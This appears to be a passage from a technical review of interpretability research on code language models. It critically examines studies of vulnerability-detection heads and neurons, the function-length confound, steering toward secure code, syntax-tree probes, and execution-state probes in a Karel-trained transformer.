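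They took 236 vulnerable and 236 non-vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and used the model without fine-tuning. Gemma-2-2b has 26 layers with 8 attention heads each. To rank the heads, they compared the vulnerable functions that the model classified correctly (TP) with the safe functions that it classified correctly (TN):

$$I_h = (\bar m_{TP} - \bar m_{TN}) + 0.5\,(\bar H_{TN} - \bar H_{TP})$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and $\bar H$ is its average entropy, which is high when the head spreads its attention over many tokens. A negative score means the head's attention is more concentrated for safe functions than for vulnerable ones. The top five heads have scores between −0.49 and −0.41, and Al Atiiq and colleagues call them safety detectors.

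The score for neurons is simpler. It is a neuron's average activation on vulnerable functions minus its average on safe ones. This score was calculated in layers 6, 7, 10 and 11, and the 20 highest-scoring neurons in layer 7 were selected for ablation.

Neither score shows that a component responds to a safety check, since a head could focus just as sharply on a bracket. Al Atiiq and colleagues plotted the top head's attention and found sharp peaks in safe functions and flat attention in vulnerable ones, but they don't name the tokens at the peaks. Adding or removing a check in a function would show whether the peaks depend on it.

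### What the ablations changed

Al Atiiq and colleagues ran three kinds of ablation. They replaced a whole layer's activations with the dataset average, set the 20 neurons to zero, and set one attention head to zero. The table gives the share of functions that the model still classified correctly.

| Removed | Vulnerable functions | Safe functions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
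| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The ablations used only functions that the model had already classified correctly, so the 100 percent is not the model's accuracy. The paper doesn't report how many functions there were, but the percentages fit 83 vulnerable and 222 safe ones. For example, the 6.02 percent reported for layer 11 matches 5 out of 83. If those were all the functions the model got right, it correctly classified only 35 percent of the vulnerable functions and 94 percent of the safe ones, and answered "safe" about four times out of five.

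That is hard to reconcile with detection by absence, where the model should answer "vulnerable" unless it finds something safe. The head ablation is a more direct test, because head 2 in layer 0 is one of the five supposed safety detectors and disabling it should make safe functions look vulnerable. By the same reconstruction, disabling it changed the model's answer for only 11 of the 222 safe functions but for 32 of the 83 vulnerable ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues describe the model's default as "vulnerable" in one place and as neutral or safe in another, and the second description fits their data better. They also call two other heads, in layers 5 and 7, causally necessary, but report no ablation of either.

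### Why removing a layer proves little

During training, later layers adapt to what earlier layers add to the residual stream. Replacing layer 11's contribution with its average over the dataset gives the 14 layers after it hidden states unlike any they received in training. The model may then fail at almost any task, even if layer 11 has no special role in finding vulnerabilities.

A drop in accuracy is even less informative when accuracy starts at 100 percent, because it can only fall. A disturbance that flipped answers at random would also lower it. A disturbance that pushed the model towards its usual answer, "safe", would mostly affect the vulnerable functions. Al Atiiq and colleagues interpret this same asymmetry as evidence that layer 11 actively signals that a flaw is present.

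The results for layer 11 don't look like a simple loss of evidence either. A model that had lost the evidence should flag about the same share of vulnerable and safe functions. This model flagged 6 percent of the vulnerable functions and, assuming it always gave one of the two answers, 35 percent of the safe ones, so it still distinguished the two groups, but in the wrong direction.

The paper reports no random controls, and a few would help a lot:

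- Remove each of the other 22 layers in turn. If many of them also reduce detection to 10 or 20 percent, layer 11 is not special.
- Zero several hundred random sets of 20 neurons in layer 7, matched for average activity. The 50.6 percent is informative only if it is far below what these produce.
- Ask the ablated model something unrelated about the same functions, such as whether they return a pointer. If it fails at that too, the ablation damaged its general ability to read code or answer questions.
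- Choose the neurons on one half of the functions and ablate them on the other half.

The neuron result is the most promising of the three, because the intervention was small and hardly affected the safe functions. But Al Atiiq and colleagues chose these neurons because they were more active on functions labelled vulnerable, so zeroing them could remove any cue that correlates with the label.

In another experiment, the researchers took the model's average activation on safe functions and injected it while the model processed vulnerable ones. This flipped over 45 percent of the answers at layer 14, but fewer than 20 percent in layers 0 to 9. The middle layers can therefore influence the answer. However, the average reflects everything typical of the safe functions in the sample, which may include their short length.

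### Function length as a rival explanation

*Mitigating fix reversal* divides PrimeVul's training functions by length into five groups of roughly equal size. In the shortest group, 0.27 percent of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38 percent in the longest. So about 60 percent of the vulnerable functions have more than 660 tokens, while the median non-vulnerable function has between 161 and 300. Al Atiiq and colleagues balanced the number of vulnerable and safe functions, but they don't describe matching them by length or setting a maximum length. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026), which keeps only functions of up to 1,024 tokens, reports that some functions in PrimeVul exceed 276,938 tokens.

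Length could explain one of their most striking results. They counted the active units in each layer and found roughly 25,000 to 220,000 for vulnerable functions but only 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. They interpret the higher counts as more intensive computation. But their formula counts the non-zero entries of a hidden state, which has only 2,304 entries in this model. The counts must therefore be totals, most likely over tokens and perhaps also over the larger set of features that their tracing tool uses.

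A total over tokens grows with the length of the function, so length may explain the difference in counts. If 50 features were active at every token (an invented figure), the counts would correspond to safe functions of 100 to 300 tokens and vulnerable ones of 500 to 4,400. Al Atiiq and colleagues report three to five times as many active units for vulnerable functions in layers 6 to 15, but the overall magnitude of the hidden states hardly differed between the groups from layer 4 to layer 23. Length may also explain why concurrency bugs activated 70 percent more units than memory bugs, though the comparison includes only nine concurrency bugs.

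The score for attention heads has the same problem. Suppose a head recognises nothing and spreads its attention evenly over all $n$ tokens. Its largest weight is $1/n$ and its entropy is $\ln n$. If the safe functions have 200 tokens and the vulnerable ones 800, its score is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{800} - \tfrac{1}{200}\right) + 0.5\,(\ln 200 - \ln 800) \approx -0.70$$

This useless head would rank above the best safety detector, which scored −0.49. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, so the effect may be smaller in practice. But attention weights add up to 1, so peaks should be sharper in short functions even if no head detected a safety check.

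### How much detectors rely on length

*Mitigating fix reversal* also measures how well length alone identifies vulnerable functions. Ranking PrimeVul's test functions by length gives an AUROC of 0.813, and fine-tuned CodeBERT reaches 0.836. When the comparison includes only functions of nearly equal length, length alone necessarily falls to about chance (0.502), and CodeBERT falls to 0.670. CodeBERT uses some information besides length, but much less than its overall score suggests.

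Repairs usually add code, so a detector that relies on length will tend to rate the repaired version as more vulnerable. CodeBERT scored the vulnerable version higher in only 41.9 percent of 564 test pairs, and in 25.8 percent of the pairs where the repair lengthened the function by more than 15 percent.

To test whether length was the cause, the researchers inserted comments from unrelated functions into the vulnerable version in each of 133 pairs that fit into the model's input. Comments don't affect a program's behaviour. CodeBERT ranked 12 percent of these pairs correctly before the change, 83 percent with enough comments to make the two versions equally long, and 91 percent with twice as many.

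The 83 percent figure dropped to 28 percent when the comments contained rows of hyphens instead of sentences. But all four kinds of padding tested, including unused variables, raised CodeBERT's score for the vulnerable version in at least 85 percent of pairs. The effect of length is therefore well established, but it is less clear whether CodeBERT can recognise the repair itself.

The shortcut depends on the training data. On BigVul, CodeBERT ranked 60.2 percent of pairs correctly. The researchers then changed BigVul's training set so that the proportion of vulnerable code rose more steeply with length, removed the repaired versions, and retrained the model. The retrained model ranked 45.3 percent of pairs correctly.

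One proposed remedy is a detector that receives the function's length as a separate input and is trained to score a vulnerable function above its repaired version. In use, it averages its output over a fixed set of lengths instead of using the function's actual length in that input. It ranked 59.4 percent of the PrimeVul pairs correctly, but its F1 was 0.193, compared with CodeBERT's 0.225, so a team that chose a detector by F1 alone would reject the improvement.

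Gemma-2-2b was not fine-tuned on PrimeVul's labels, so it may not have learned this link. *SoK* (2025) found that language models' F1 in vulnerability detection rises with function length, and suggests that longer functions may be easier for them. F1 also rises when a larger share of the functions is vulnerable, so this is weak evidence about how the models decide. Even if Gemma's answers don't depend on length, the scores used to select its heads and neurons still could, because they compare a group of long functions with a group of short ones. Repeating the analysis on functions of equal length would be an easy way to check.

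### Sparse features and Java bugs

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoder features rather than single heads and neurons. They ran buggy Java functions and their repaired versions through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, without fine-tuning either model, and encoded the hidden states with existing autoencoders. They selected the features whose activity differed most between the buggy and repaired versions, then used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to label single functions as buggy or not.

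The best F1 scores were 0.89 on the 90 bugs in GitBug-Java, 0.76 on 488 bugs from Defects4J, and 0.67 on 162 bugs that researchers had inserted into HumanEval programs. These scores beat word-frequency classifiers, as well as fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT, a general text model.

These scores are less impressive than they look. A detector that flags every function in a balanced test set has 50 percent precision and 100 percent recall, so its F1 is also 0.67. The 0.89 comes from a fifth of 180 functions, or about 36, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the accuracy of a detector that gets 32 of 36 right runs from roughly 75 to 96 percent. Melo and colleagues also tried every layer and several numbers of features, and they describe no separate validation set. If they chose the best combination using the test functions, the score is too high.

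Melo and colleagues didn't train the same classifier on the raw hidden states, so the comparison can't show whether the autoencoders helped. It suggests that the hidden states contain information that separates buggy functions from repaired ones. That information may not concern the bug, because the method selects any feature that changes with the repair, including one that responds to an added `if`. Melo and colleagues also include no length baseline, although picking the shorter Java method worked well in RXSynth.

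Their examples leave the same doubt. One buggy method builds a database address and adds a slash even when no database name follows. A GPT-2 feature is highly active where the code joins the parts of the address, but the repaired method joins them too. Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns. They cite work in which autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised transformer produced features that seemed about as interpretable as those from a trained one.

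### Where a weakness is readable and where it has an effect

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared the information that probes can detect in a code-generating model with the information that affects its output. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had the model write several Python programs for the same request, used the static analyser CodeQL to label each one safe or vulnerable, and paired safe programs with vulnerable ones. The pairs cover five weaknesses.

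Probes on whole layers distinguished safe from vulnerable programs with 71 to 87 percent accuracy. Yan and Yao then disabled attention heads one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the safe program changed:

$$\Delta = \big[L'(\text{safe}) - L'(\text{vuln})\big] - \big[L(\text{safe}) - L(\text{vuln})\big]$$

$L$ is the average log-probability per token that the intact model gives a program, and $L'$ is the same quantity with the head disabled. If disabling the head lowers the preference for safe code from 0.10 to 0.02, for example, $\Delta$ is −0.08, which means the head normally shifts the model towards safe code.

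A head's rank by probe accuracy was almost unrelated to its effect on the output, with correlations between −0.07 and +0.02. Yan and Yao tested only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes out of 1,024. This selection could weaken the correlation, and an untested head may have a larger effect than any they tested. Still, the result is a clear reason not to assume that the heads with the most readable information drive the output.

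Next, they steered the model while it wrote code. They added the average difference in activations between safe and vulnerable programs at the most influential heads, along with a second direction meant to keep the code correct. They used CodeQL to check the code for vulnerabilities and GPT-4.1 to judge whether it worked.

| Weakness | Vulnerable before | Vulnerable after | Correct before | Correct after |
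|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 94.1% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 3.9% | 90.2% | 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 37.2% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 30.0% | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 60.8% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that these directions influence the code. Each weakness had only 51 to 70 test questions, and Yan and Yao chose the steering strength and the number of heads using those same questions. When they chose these settings using separate data, the steered model still scored higher than the unsteered one on a combined measure of safety and correctness for four of the five weaknesses. They write that random directions and random heads had no such effect, but they give no figures.

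Choosing heads by effect rather than by probe accuracy helped most with cross-site scripting, where a web page includes a visitor's text without making it harmless. Steering with only the safety direction lowered the vulnerability rate to 17.6 percent with the heads chosen by effect and to 52.9 percent with those chosen by probe accuracy. But on the combined measure, the heads chosen by probe accuracy did better for three of the five weaknesses, because steering the heads chosen by effect broke more of the code.

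### One notion of vulnerability, or many habits

A model could write safer code without having a general notion of vulnerability. Deserialisation turns stored data back into objects, and it is unsafe if the data can make the program run hidden code. In 71 percent of the training pairs for this weakness, the safe program replaced a dangerous library call with a safe one, so the steering direction may only encode a preference for the safe call. For path traversal, where a file name leads outside the intended folder, 64 percent of pairs had no clear type of fix, and steering hardly reduced the weakness. Yan and Yao observe that steering tends to work better when the training pairs share a fix, though five weaknesses are too few to establish this.

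If a model had a general notion of vulnerability, a direction learned from deserialisation should also reduce cross-site scripting and make the model more likely to classify a safe function as safe. Yan and Yao built a separate direction for each weakness and don't report applying one weakness's direction to another. They also don't test the directions on detection, so their results can't confirm or refute the Gemma mechanism.

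The best evidence of what general language models encode about vulnerable code comes from *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, which trained linear probes on the hidden states of 67 models and tested whether the probes ranked a vulnerable function above its repair. On pairs that differed in length by less than 5 percent, the median probe was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for word frequencies. So the hidden states contain something about the repair that length doesn't explain. But on the 125 pairs where the repair removed code, the median fell to 55 percent, which suggests that the probes mostly recognise the kind of code that repairs add.

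For six models, the researchers compared the models' own answers with the probes on the same scale. The answers ranked only 50 to 57 percent of all pairs correctly, while the probes ranked 81 to 82 percent correctly. Much of the information that the probes detect therefore goes unused in the models' answers. The researchers didn't steer the models along the probe's direction to see whether their answers would change. Doing so on pairs of equal length, including repairs that delete code, would test whether a model can use this information to recognise a vulnerability or only to notice that a typical safety check is present.

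## Syntax: what can be read from attention and hidden states

A probe for syntax is easier to evaluate than one for vulnerability, because a parser computes the correct tree for any valid program, while experts often disagree about whether a function is vulnerable. Several studies from 2022 report that probes can recover much of the syntax tree from the hidden states of CodeBERT and similar models. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand et al., 2024) argues that these results depend on untested assumptions and that the models miss an important class of relations.

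### A tree from distances

Take the check that repairs `last_price`:

```c
if (count < 1) return 0;
```

Without punctuation, this line has six tokens. The top node of its tree is the if statement, whose children are the keyword `if`, the comparison and the return statement. The comparison contains `count`, `<` and `1`, and the return statement contains `return` and `0`.

The distance between two tokens is the number of edges on the path between them in the tree. `count` and `1` have the same parent, so their distance is 2. The path from `1` to `return` goes up to the comparison and the if statement, then down to the return statement and `return`, so the distance is 4.

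A structural probe looks for a matrix $B$ that turns hidden states into vectors whose squared distances match these tree distances:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_{\mathrm{tree}}(i,j)$$

The distances are squared because squared distances can match the distances in a tree exactly. This works if each edge has its own axis, at right angles to all the others, and crossing an edge means moving one unit along its axis. `1` and `return` are four edges apart, so they differ by one unit on each of four axes, and by Pythagoras their squared distance is 4. Training adjusts $B$ on programs with known trees and leaves the model unchanged.

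To rebuild a tree, one can take the predicted distances between neighbouring tokens and keep splitting the line at the largest. The predictions here are invented:

| Between | True distance | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| `if` and `count` | 3 | 3.1 |
| `count` and `<` | 2 | 1.9 |
| `<` and `1` | 2 | 2.2 |
| `1` and `return` | 4 | 3.8 |
| `return` and `0` | 2 | 2.0 |

The first split separates `if count < 1` from `return 0`, and the second separates `if` from `count < 1`. These splits correctly recover the comparison and the return statement. They also create the group `if count < 1`, which is not in the real tree, because every split makes two parts and the if statement has three children. Only the order of the distances matters, so the predicted distances can be somewhat inaccurate without changing the result.

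### Three tests of CodeBERT

In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) fitted such a probe to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. In Python, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was highest at layer 5, at 0.85 for CodeBERT and 0.86 for GraphCodeBERT. It was already 0.60 for CodeBERT's input vectors, which contain only each token's identity and position. Wan and colleagues take GraphCodeBERT's lead as a sign that including syntax in pretraining helps, but the lead is only 0.01, and GraphCodeBERT adds data flow, not syntax trees.

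They also calculated, for each attention head, the share of weights above 0.3 that connected tokens with the same parent. The share was 67.25 percent for the best head in CodeBERT and 59 percent for the best in GraphCodeBERT. These are the highest of 144 heads per model, and they did not compare them with results for randomly chosen pairs of tokens.

The third test rebuilt trees without training a probe. It compared how neighbouring tokens distribute their attention and split the program where the difference was largest. The F1 for tree nodes was 45.4 percent for CodeBERT and 51.3 percent for GraphCodeBERT. A rule that uses no model and always splits off the first token scored 26.4 percent. Adding a preference for trees of the shape this rule produces raised the models' scores to 50.2 and 54.8 percent. The models' scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best from many combinations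 of layers, heads and distance measures.

### Recovering labels as well

Hernández López and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, objected that Wan and colleagues compared real syntax trees with binary trees that have no labels. Their own probe recovers the labels too. It first converts the tree into a binary one by adding artificial nodes, then describes each gap between neighbouring tokens by the height and label of the node that joins them. For the check above, this gives:

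| Gap | Height | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `if` and `count` | 4 | if statement |
| `count` and `<` | 2 | comparison |
| `<` and `1` | 1 | artificial |
| `1` and `return` | 3 | artificial |
| `return` and `0` | 1 | return statement |

Splitting at the greatest height first and then removing the artificial nodes recovers the original tree exactly. The probe projects the hidden states from 768 dimensions to 128, then predicts the labels and the order of the heights. It was trained on 20,000 programs per language. A predicted node counts as correct only if its label, first token and last token are all right.

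| Hidden states from | F1, Python | F1, JavaScript | F1, Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, before the first layer | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, trained on English text | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeT5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

An F1 of 0.75 means that about a quarter of the nodes are wrong, although the paper claims to recover the whole syntax tree. A parser is a better choice for a tool that needs the tree.

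RoBERTa, which was trained on English text, achieves 82 to 84 percent of GraphCodeBERT's improvement over the better baseline, so most of what the probe finds doesn't require training on code. RoBERTa may encode neighbouring words and matching brackets, and the probe could learn the grammar from these cues using its 20,000 training programs.

The probe worked best with 64 to 128 dimensions, so Hernández López and colleagues conclude that the models store syntax in a small part of their hidden states. But this result is partly due to the probe's design. Its matrix can select directions but can't stretch or shrink them, so with all 768 dimensions it could only rotate the hidden states and would have to include everything unrelated to syntax.

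### Control flow and data dependence

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Code Pre-trained Models Powerful to Learn Code Syntax and Semantics?*, doubt that distances are the right thing to probe. In one function, the variables `a` and `b` in a condition are two edges apart, while the same `a` is four edges from an `a` in the return statement. But in CodeBERT's hidden states, the two `a`s are closer together (65.8) than `a` and `b` are (85.5).

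This objection is valid for raw distances between hidden states. A structural probe instead measures distances after multiplying the states by a learned matrix, which can discard the directions that encode the name and keep those that encode position in the tree.

Ma and colleagues instead trained classifiers to answer questions about pairs of code fragments, such as whether they belong to the same statement. They also tested three relations that go beyond syntax: control flow, control dependence and data dependence. In the repaired `last_price`, control flow connects the check `count < 1` to whatever can run next. The statement `return 0` has a control dependence on that check, which determines whether it runs. The expression `prices[count - 1]` has a data dependence on the parameter `count`, whose value it uses.

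Pretrained models generally beat copies with random weights on these tasks, and the advantage mostly grew in deeper layers. However, tokens in the same statement are usually close together in the text, so position alone can partly solve the same-statement test, as Ma and colleagues note.

They also counted the attention heads that give significantly more weight to related tokens than to unrelated ones. In CodeBERT on Java, 133 of 144 heads did so for data dependence, 129 for control flow and 65 for control dependence. With more than 10,000 inputs, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so these counts are weak evidence of how strongly a head favours a relation. Simple cues may also explain why data dependence and control flow rank highest, since data dependence often connects two uses of the same name and control flow often connects neighbouring statements.

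An expanded version from 2024, *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, covers seven models, including StarCoder and CodeLlama-7b. For syntax, the Matthews correlation, a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, was above 0.7 in many layers of the smaller models. Scores for the other relations were lower and more varied. They were lowest for control flow, even though so many heads had favoured it in the attention test. The large models did not do much better than the smaller ones, and their shallower layers did better than their deeper ones.

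### What the models may be missing

Anand and colleagues studied models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They divided tokens into identifiers and syntactic tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets. They conclude that the models encode relations within each group but not between the two groups. In the check above, `if` would be connected to `<` but not to `count`. They argue that such a model can't work out which branch of a program will run.

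Anand and colleagues disagree with Wan and colleagues partly about the attention threshold. A threshold of 0.3 keeps only 0.14 percent of CodeBERT's weights. The weights for one token add up to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3. The threshold therefore misses most relations in a large statement, and recall can be very low even when precision is high. Anand and colleagues found the best balance between the two at a threshold of 0.05, where the best heads recovered 30 to 40 percent of syntactic relations and about 50 percent of data-flow relations.

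They are right that a head with 67 percent precision hasn't necessarily captured the tree, but when one head has low recall, other heads may cover the relations it misses. They add that heads with high precision often just attend to the next token. This is less of a problem for Wan and colleagues, who say they excluded adjacent tokens from the relations they counted.

The threshold also explains why the two studies disagree about layers. Wan and colleagues found the best alignment in deep layers, where a few heads have precise, strong weights. The other study, which used a lower threshold and included recall, found that alignment in models like CodeBERT declined with depth.

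The evidence that attention misses relations between syntactic tokens and identifiers is weaker than it looks. Anand and colleagues turned each head's weights into a graph and counted the changes needed to make that graph match the correct one. The count per token was 1.5 to 2 times higher for the full syntax graph than for a graph with only the relations among syntactic tokens. They infer that the heads lack the relations found only in the full graph.

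But the count rises whenever a head finds fewer than half of the additional relations. Suppose the small graph has 100 edges and the full one 300, and a head finds 30 percent of each kind, with no false edges. The head's graph then has 30 edges among syntactic tokens and 60 that involve identifiers. Matching the small graph takes 130 changes (60 deletions and 70 additions), while matching the full graph takes 210 additions, about 1.6 times as many. A head that is equally bad at both kinds of relation would therefore produce the reported result.

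Their test of hidden states is more direct. They group pairs of tokens into clusters by label, without training a classifier, and check whether new pairs fall into the right cluster. One task is to tell whether two tokens share a parent, and another is to find their distance in the tree, from 2 to 6. The table shows the published accuracies for the last layer, averaged across labels. Guessing would give 50 percent for shared parents and 20 percent for distance.

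| Model | Distance: keyword and any token | Distance: keyword and identifier | Same parent: keyword and any token | Same parent: keyword and identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 70.6% | 61.0% | 81.5% | 80.5% |
| CodeT5 | 71.2% | 61.2% | 86.5% | 83.0% |
| CodeT5+ 220M | 65.2% | 66.6% | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| CodeT5+ 770M | 64.6% | 63.4% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| CodeGen 3.7B | 56.8% | 61.0% | 80.5% | 80.0% |

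Relations with identifiers are clearly harder to recover in only two of these five models, and only for exact distance. All five identify a shared parent almost as well for a keyword and an identifier as for tokens in general. These results therefore don't fit the strong claim that models fail to encode such relations, although exact distances are hard to recover.

The kind of probe matters here too. Clustering uses the hidden states as they are, while AST-Probe and the probes of Wan and colleagues learn which directions to use. If syntax takes up a small part of the hidden state, clustering may miss information that a trained probe would find. Anand and colleagues argue that a simple linear probe is unsuitable because the labels usually needed more clusters than there were labels, which they take as a sign of non-linear encoding. But in several models, including CodeGen, the five labels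 for the distance between keywords and identifiers needed exactly five clusters.

### Do larger models encode less?

In the last layer, accuracy on distances between keywords and identifiers falls from 67 percent in CodeT5+ 220M to 63 percent in the 770M version and 55 percent in the 2B version. In a middle layer, the three score 61, 64 and 61 percent, with no clear decline. The test also covers only the 2B model's encoder, which follows the design of a 350-million-parameter model. Most of the 2B model's parameters are in its decoder.

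Decoders score lower, but the test puts them at a disadvantage. Anand and colleagues illustrate the task with `if var1:`, where the distance from `if` to `var1` is 2, and `if var1 == var2:`, where it is 3. A decoder reads from left to right, and the text up to `var1` is the same in both cases. The hidden states of `if` and `var1` are therefore the same too, so no probe on those two states could get both distances right.

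Size may therefore matter less than architecture and the choice of layer. The results show that how much syntax can be read from a model is a poor guide to how useful the model is. A version of CodeT5+ 220M that can summarise and retrieve code without further training scored 66 percent on shared parents of keywords and identifiers, compared with 83.5 percent for the ordinary version. Anand and colleagues suspect that larger and fine-tuned models rely on memorised code and shortcuts, but these experiments don't test that.

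*DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) examined much smaller networks built to detect duplicated code, summarise code or write comments. It found that these networks capture abstract syntactic patterns useful for their tasks but have a limited ability to learn the full syntax. Adding parameters without changing the architecture helped somewhat, but slowed training and led to overfitting.

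Their probe predicts the positions of nodes, the connections between them and the vectors that the network's own preprocessing gives them. It doesn't use a binary tree, as AST-Probe does, because that would give small networks far too many values to predict, in one example over 4,000 from an input of 128. A good score on the vectors may show only that the network has retained its input. This makes the results hard to compare with those for CodeBERT.

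### Controls for a probe

In the random-label control, each distinct token gets a fixed random label, so `count` might always be "type 7", and the same kind of probe is trained to predict these labels. Suppose the probe scores 95 percent on the real labels. If it scores 80 percent on the random ones, much of the 95 percent could be memorisation. A score of 30 percent would make that explanation much less likely.

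Another control uses an untrained model with the same architecture. Even random layers pass on the identity and position of tokens, so the difference between the trained and untrained models shows what training added. It doesn't show whether the model learned syntax or just became better at combining information from nearby tokens.

A surface-text baseline helps with that. It gives the probe only each token, its position and perhaps a few neighbouring tokens. In code this baseline could be strong, since brackets and keywords reveal much of the structure.

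| Study | Random labels | Untrained model | Surface-text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | No | No | Token vectors; trees of fixed or random shape |
| AST-Probe | No | Yes, with trained token vectors | Token vectors |
| Ma and colleagues, 2022 | No | Yes | Token vectors |
| Anand and colleagues | No | No | No |

None of these studies tested a probe on the neighbouring tokens alone, without a model. The RoBERTa result comes closest to showing why that baseline matters, because AST-Probe achieved most of its success even with a model of English. A control with random labels matters less for the clustering method, which trains no classifier, although the method still learns its clusters from labelled pairs.

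One could test whether a model uses the syntax that AST-Probe finds by removing the probe's 128-dimensional subspace while the model fills in missing tokens, then checking whether its predictions worsen more for brackets and keywords than for other tokens. Removing 128 random dimensions would provide a comparison.

### Estimating the effect of a change in code

*Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio et al., 2023) examines predictions instead of hidden states. Its method, `do_code`, estimates how a change in the code affects a model's predictions for different kinds of token. The method is meant to remove the influence of confounders, properties such as length that are related to both the change and the predictions.

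Let $T$ be 1 for buggy code and 0 for repaired code, $Y$ the probability that the model gives to the correct bracket, and $Z$ the length of the function. The adjusted average is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T=t)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=t, Z=z]\,P(Z=z)$$

and the effect of the bug is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T=0)]$$

The expression $do(T=t)$ means that someone sets $T$ to that value, as in an experiment, instead of merely observing it. In an invented example, half of all functions are long, but 80 percent of the buggy ones and 20 percent of the repaired ones are:

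| | Short functions | Long functions | Plain average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Repaired | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

In the plain averages, bugs seem to make brackets easier to predict by 0.10. After adjustment, they make it slightly harder, by 0.02.

Palacio and colleagues found that their models were sensitive to changes in syntax. All except the BERT-like model learned to predict tokens related to blocks of code, such as brackets and semicolons, with less confounding bias than other constructs. This doesn't mean that the models represent blocks as a parser does, because brackets are frequent and often easy to predict from nearby text.

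The adjustment works only if $Z$ includes every important confounder and both versions of the code occur at every value of $Z$. $Z$ must also exclude anything the change affects. For example, if a repair makes a function longer, adjusting for length removes some of the repair's effect. When a researcher can edit the code directly, comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit avoids most of these assumptions.

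### Neurons shared between languages

More recently, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined whether a general language model has separate machinery for each programming language. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, they gave two Llama-based models translation tasks between programming languages and compared which neurons were active for 11 languages and English. Neurons specific to a language were mostly in the lower layers, while those exclusive to a single programming language tended to be near the top. They could not isolate language-specific neurons for languages that closely resembled several others. When they decoded the middle layers into words during translation, the results were closest to English, including programming keywords.

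*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* examined Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on five programming languages. It found language-specific neurons and a shared set that supports code generation in general. Lower layers mainly encoded the syntax of particular languages, and middle layers encoded concepts that the languages share.

A neuron that is active in several programming languages may be responding to shared spellings rather than shared grammar. C, Java and JavaScript all use `if`, `return` and `{`, so a neuron that responds to those spellings would be active in all three. A better test would use constructs that look different but do the same thing, such as blocks, which Java marks with braces and Python with indentation. If disabling a neuron impairs the model's handling of both, and disabling random neurons with similar activity does not, the neuron probably does more than recognise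 a spelling.

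## Program behaviour: execution states and the roles of variables

A syntax tree doesn't show what happens when a program runs. The tree for `last_price` has the same shape whether the function checks `count < 1` or `count < 0`, but only the first check catches an empty array. To tell them apart, a model needs some information about the values that variables take during execution. Researchers have looked for this information in models using programs in an artificial language, where they can compute the exact state after every command, and using ordinary code, where they ask what a variable is used for.

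### A robot with five commands

Karel is a teaching language from the 1970s in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on Karel programs and examples of their effects. Their version of Karel has five commands. `move` takes the robot one space forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it in place, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` change the number of markers on its space. This version has no loops or conditions, so every command leads to exactly one new state.

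The training data came from 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands, each run on five random grids of 8 by 8 spaces. Each training text contained the five starting grids, the five resulting grids and then the program, but none of the states in between. The model was trained only to predict the next token. At test time it had to write a program for five pairs of grids that it hadn't seen. By the end of training, 92.4 percent of its programs turned all five starting grids into the right results.

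Most of this progress came late. During the first half of training, only about 10 percent of the programs were correct, and they were often very repetitive. At one point the model wrote nine `pickMarker` commands for every pair of grids. In the third quarter its programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25 percent. The rest of the improvement came in the last quarter.

Jin and Rinard took snapshots throughout training and probed the model's hidden states, averaged over all layers, as it wrote programs. The probes had to predict which way the robot faced, how far it was from its starting position, and whether it faced an obstacle. The score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies. At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2 percent when predicting the state that would follow the model's next command, and small networks with one and two hidden layers scored 79.1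 and 82.3 percent.

In the second half of training, these scores rose together with the share of correct programs, and a linear fit on one explained 82 to 90 percent of the variation in the other. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on about ten snapshots, and any two quantities that improve steadily during training will correlate. A high score can also mean very little. Some early snapshots scored well simply because the model was writing only a few different programs, such as ones that pick up markers without ever moving the robot.

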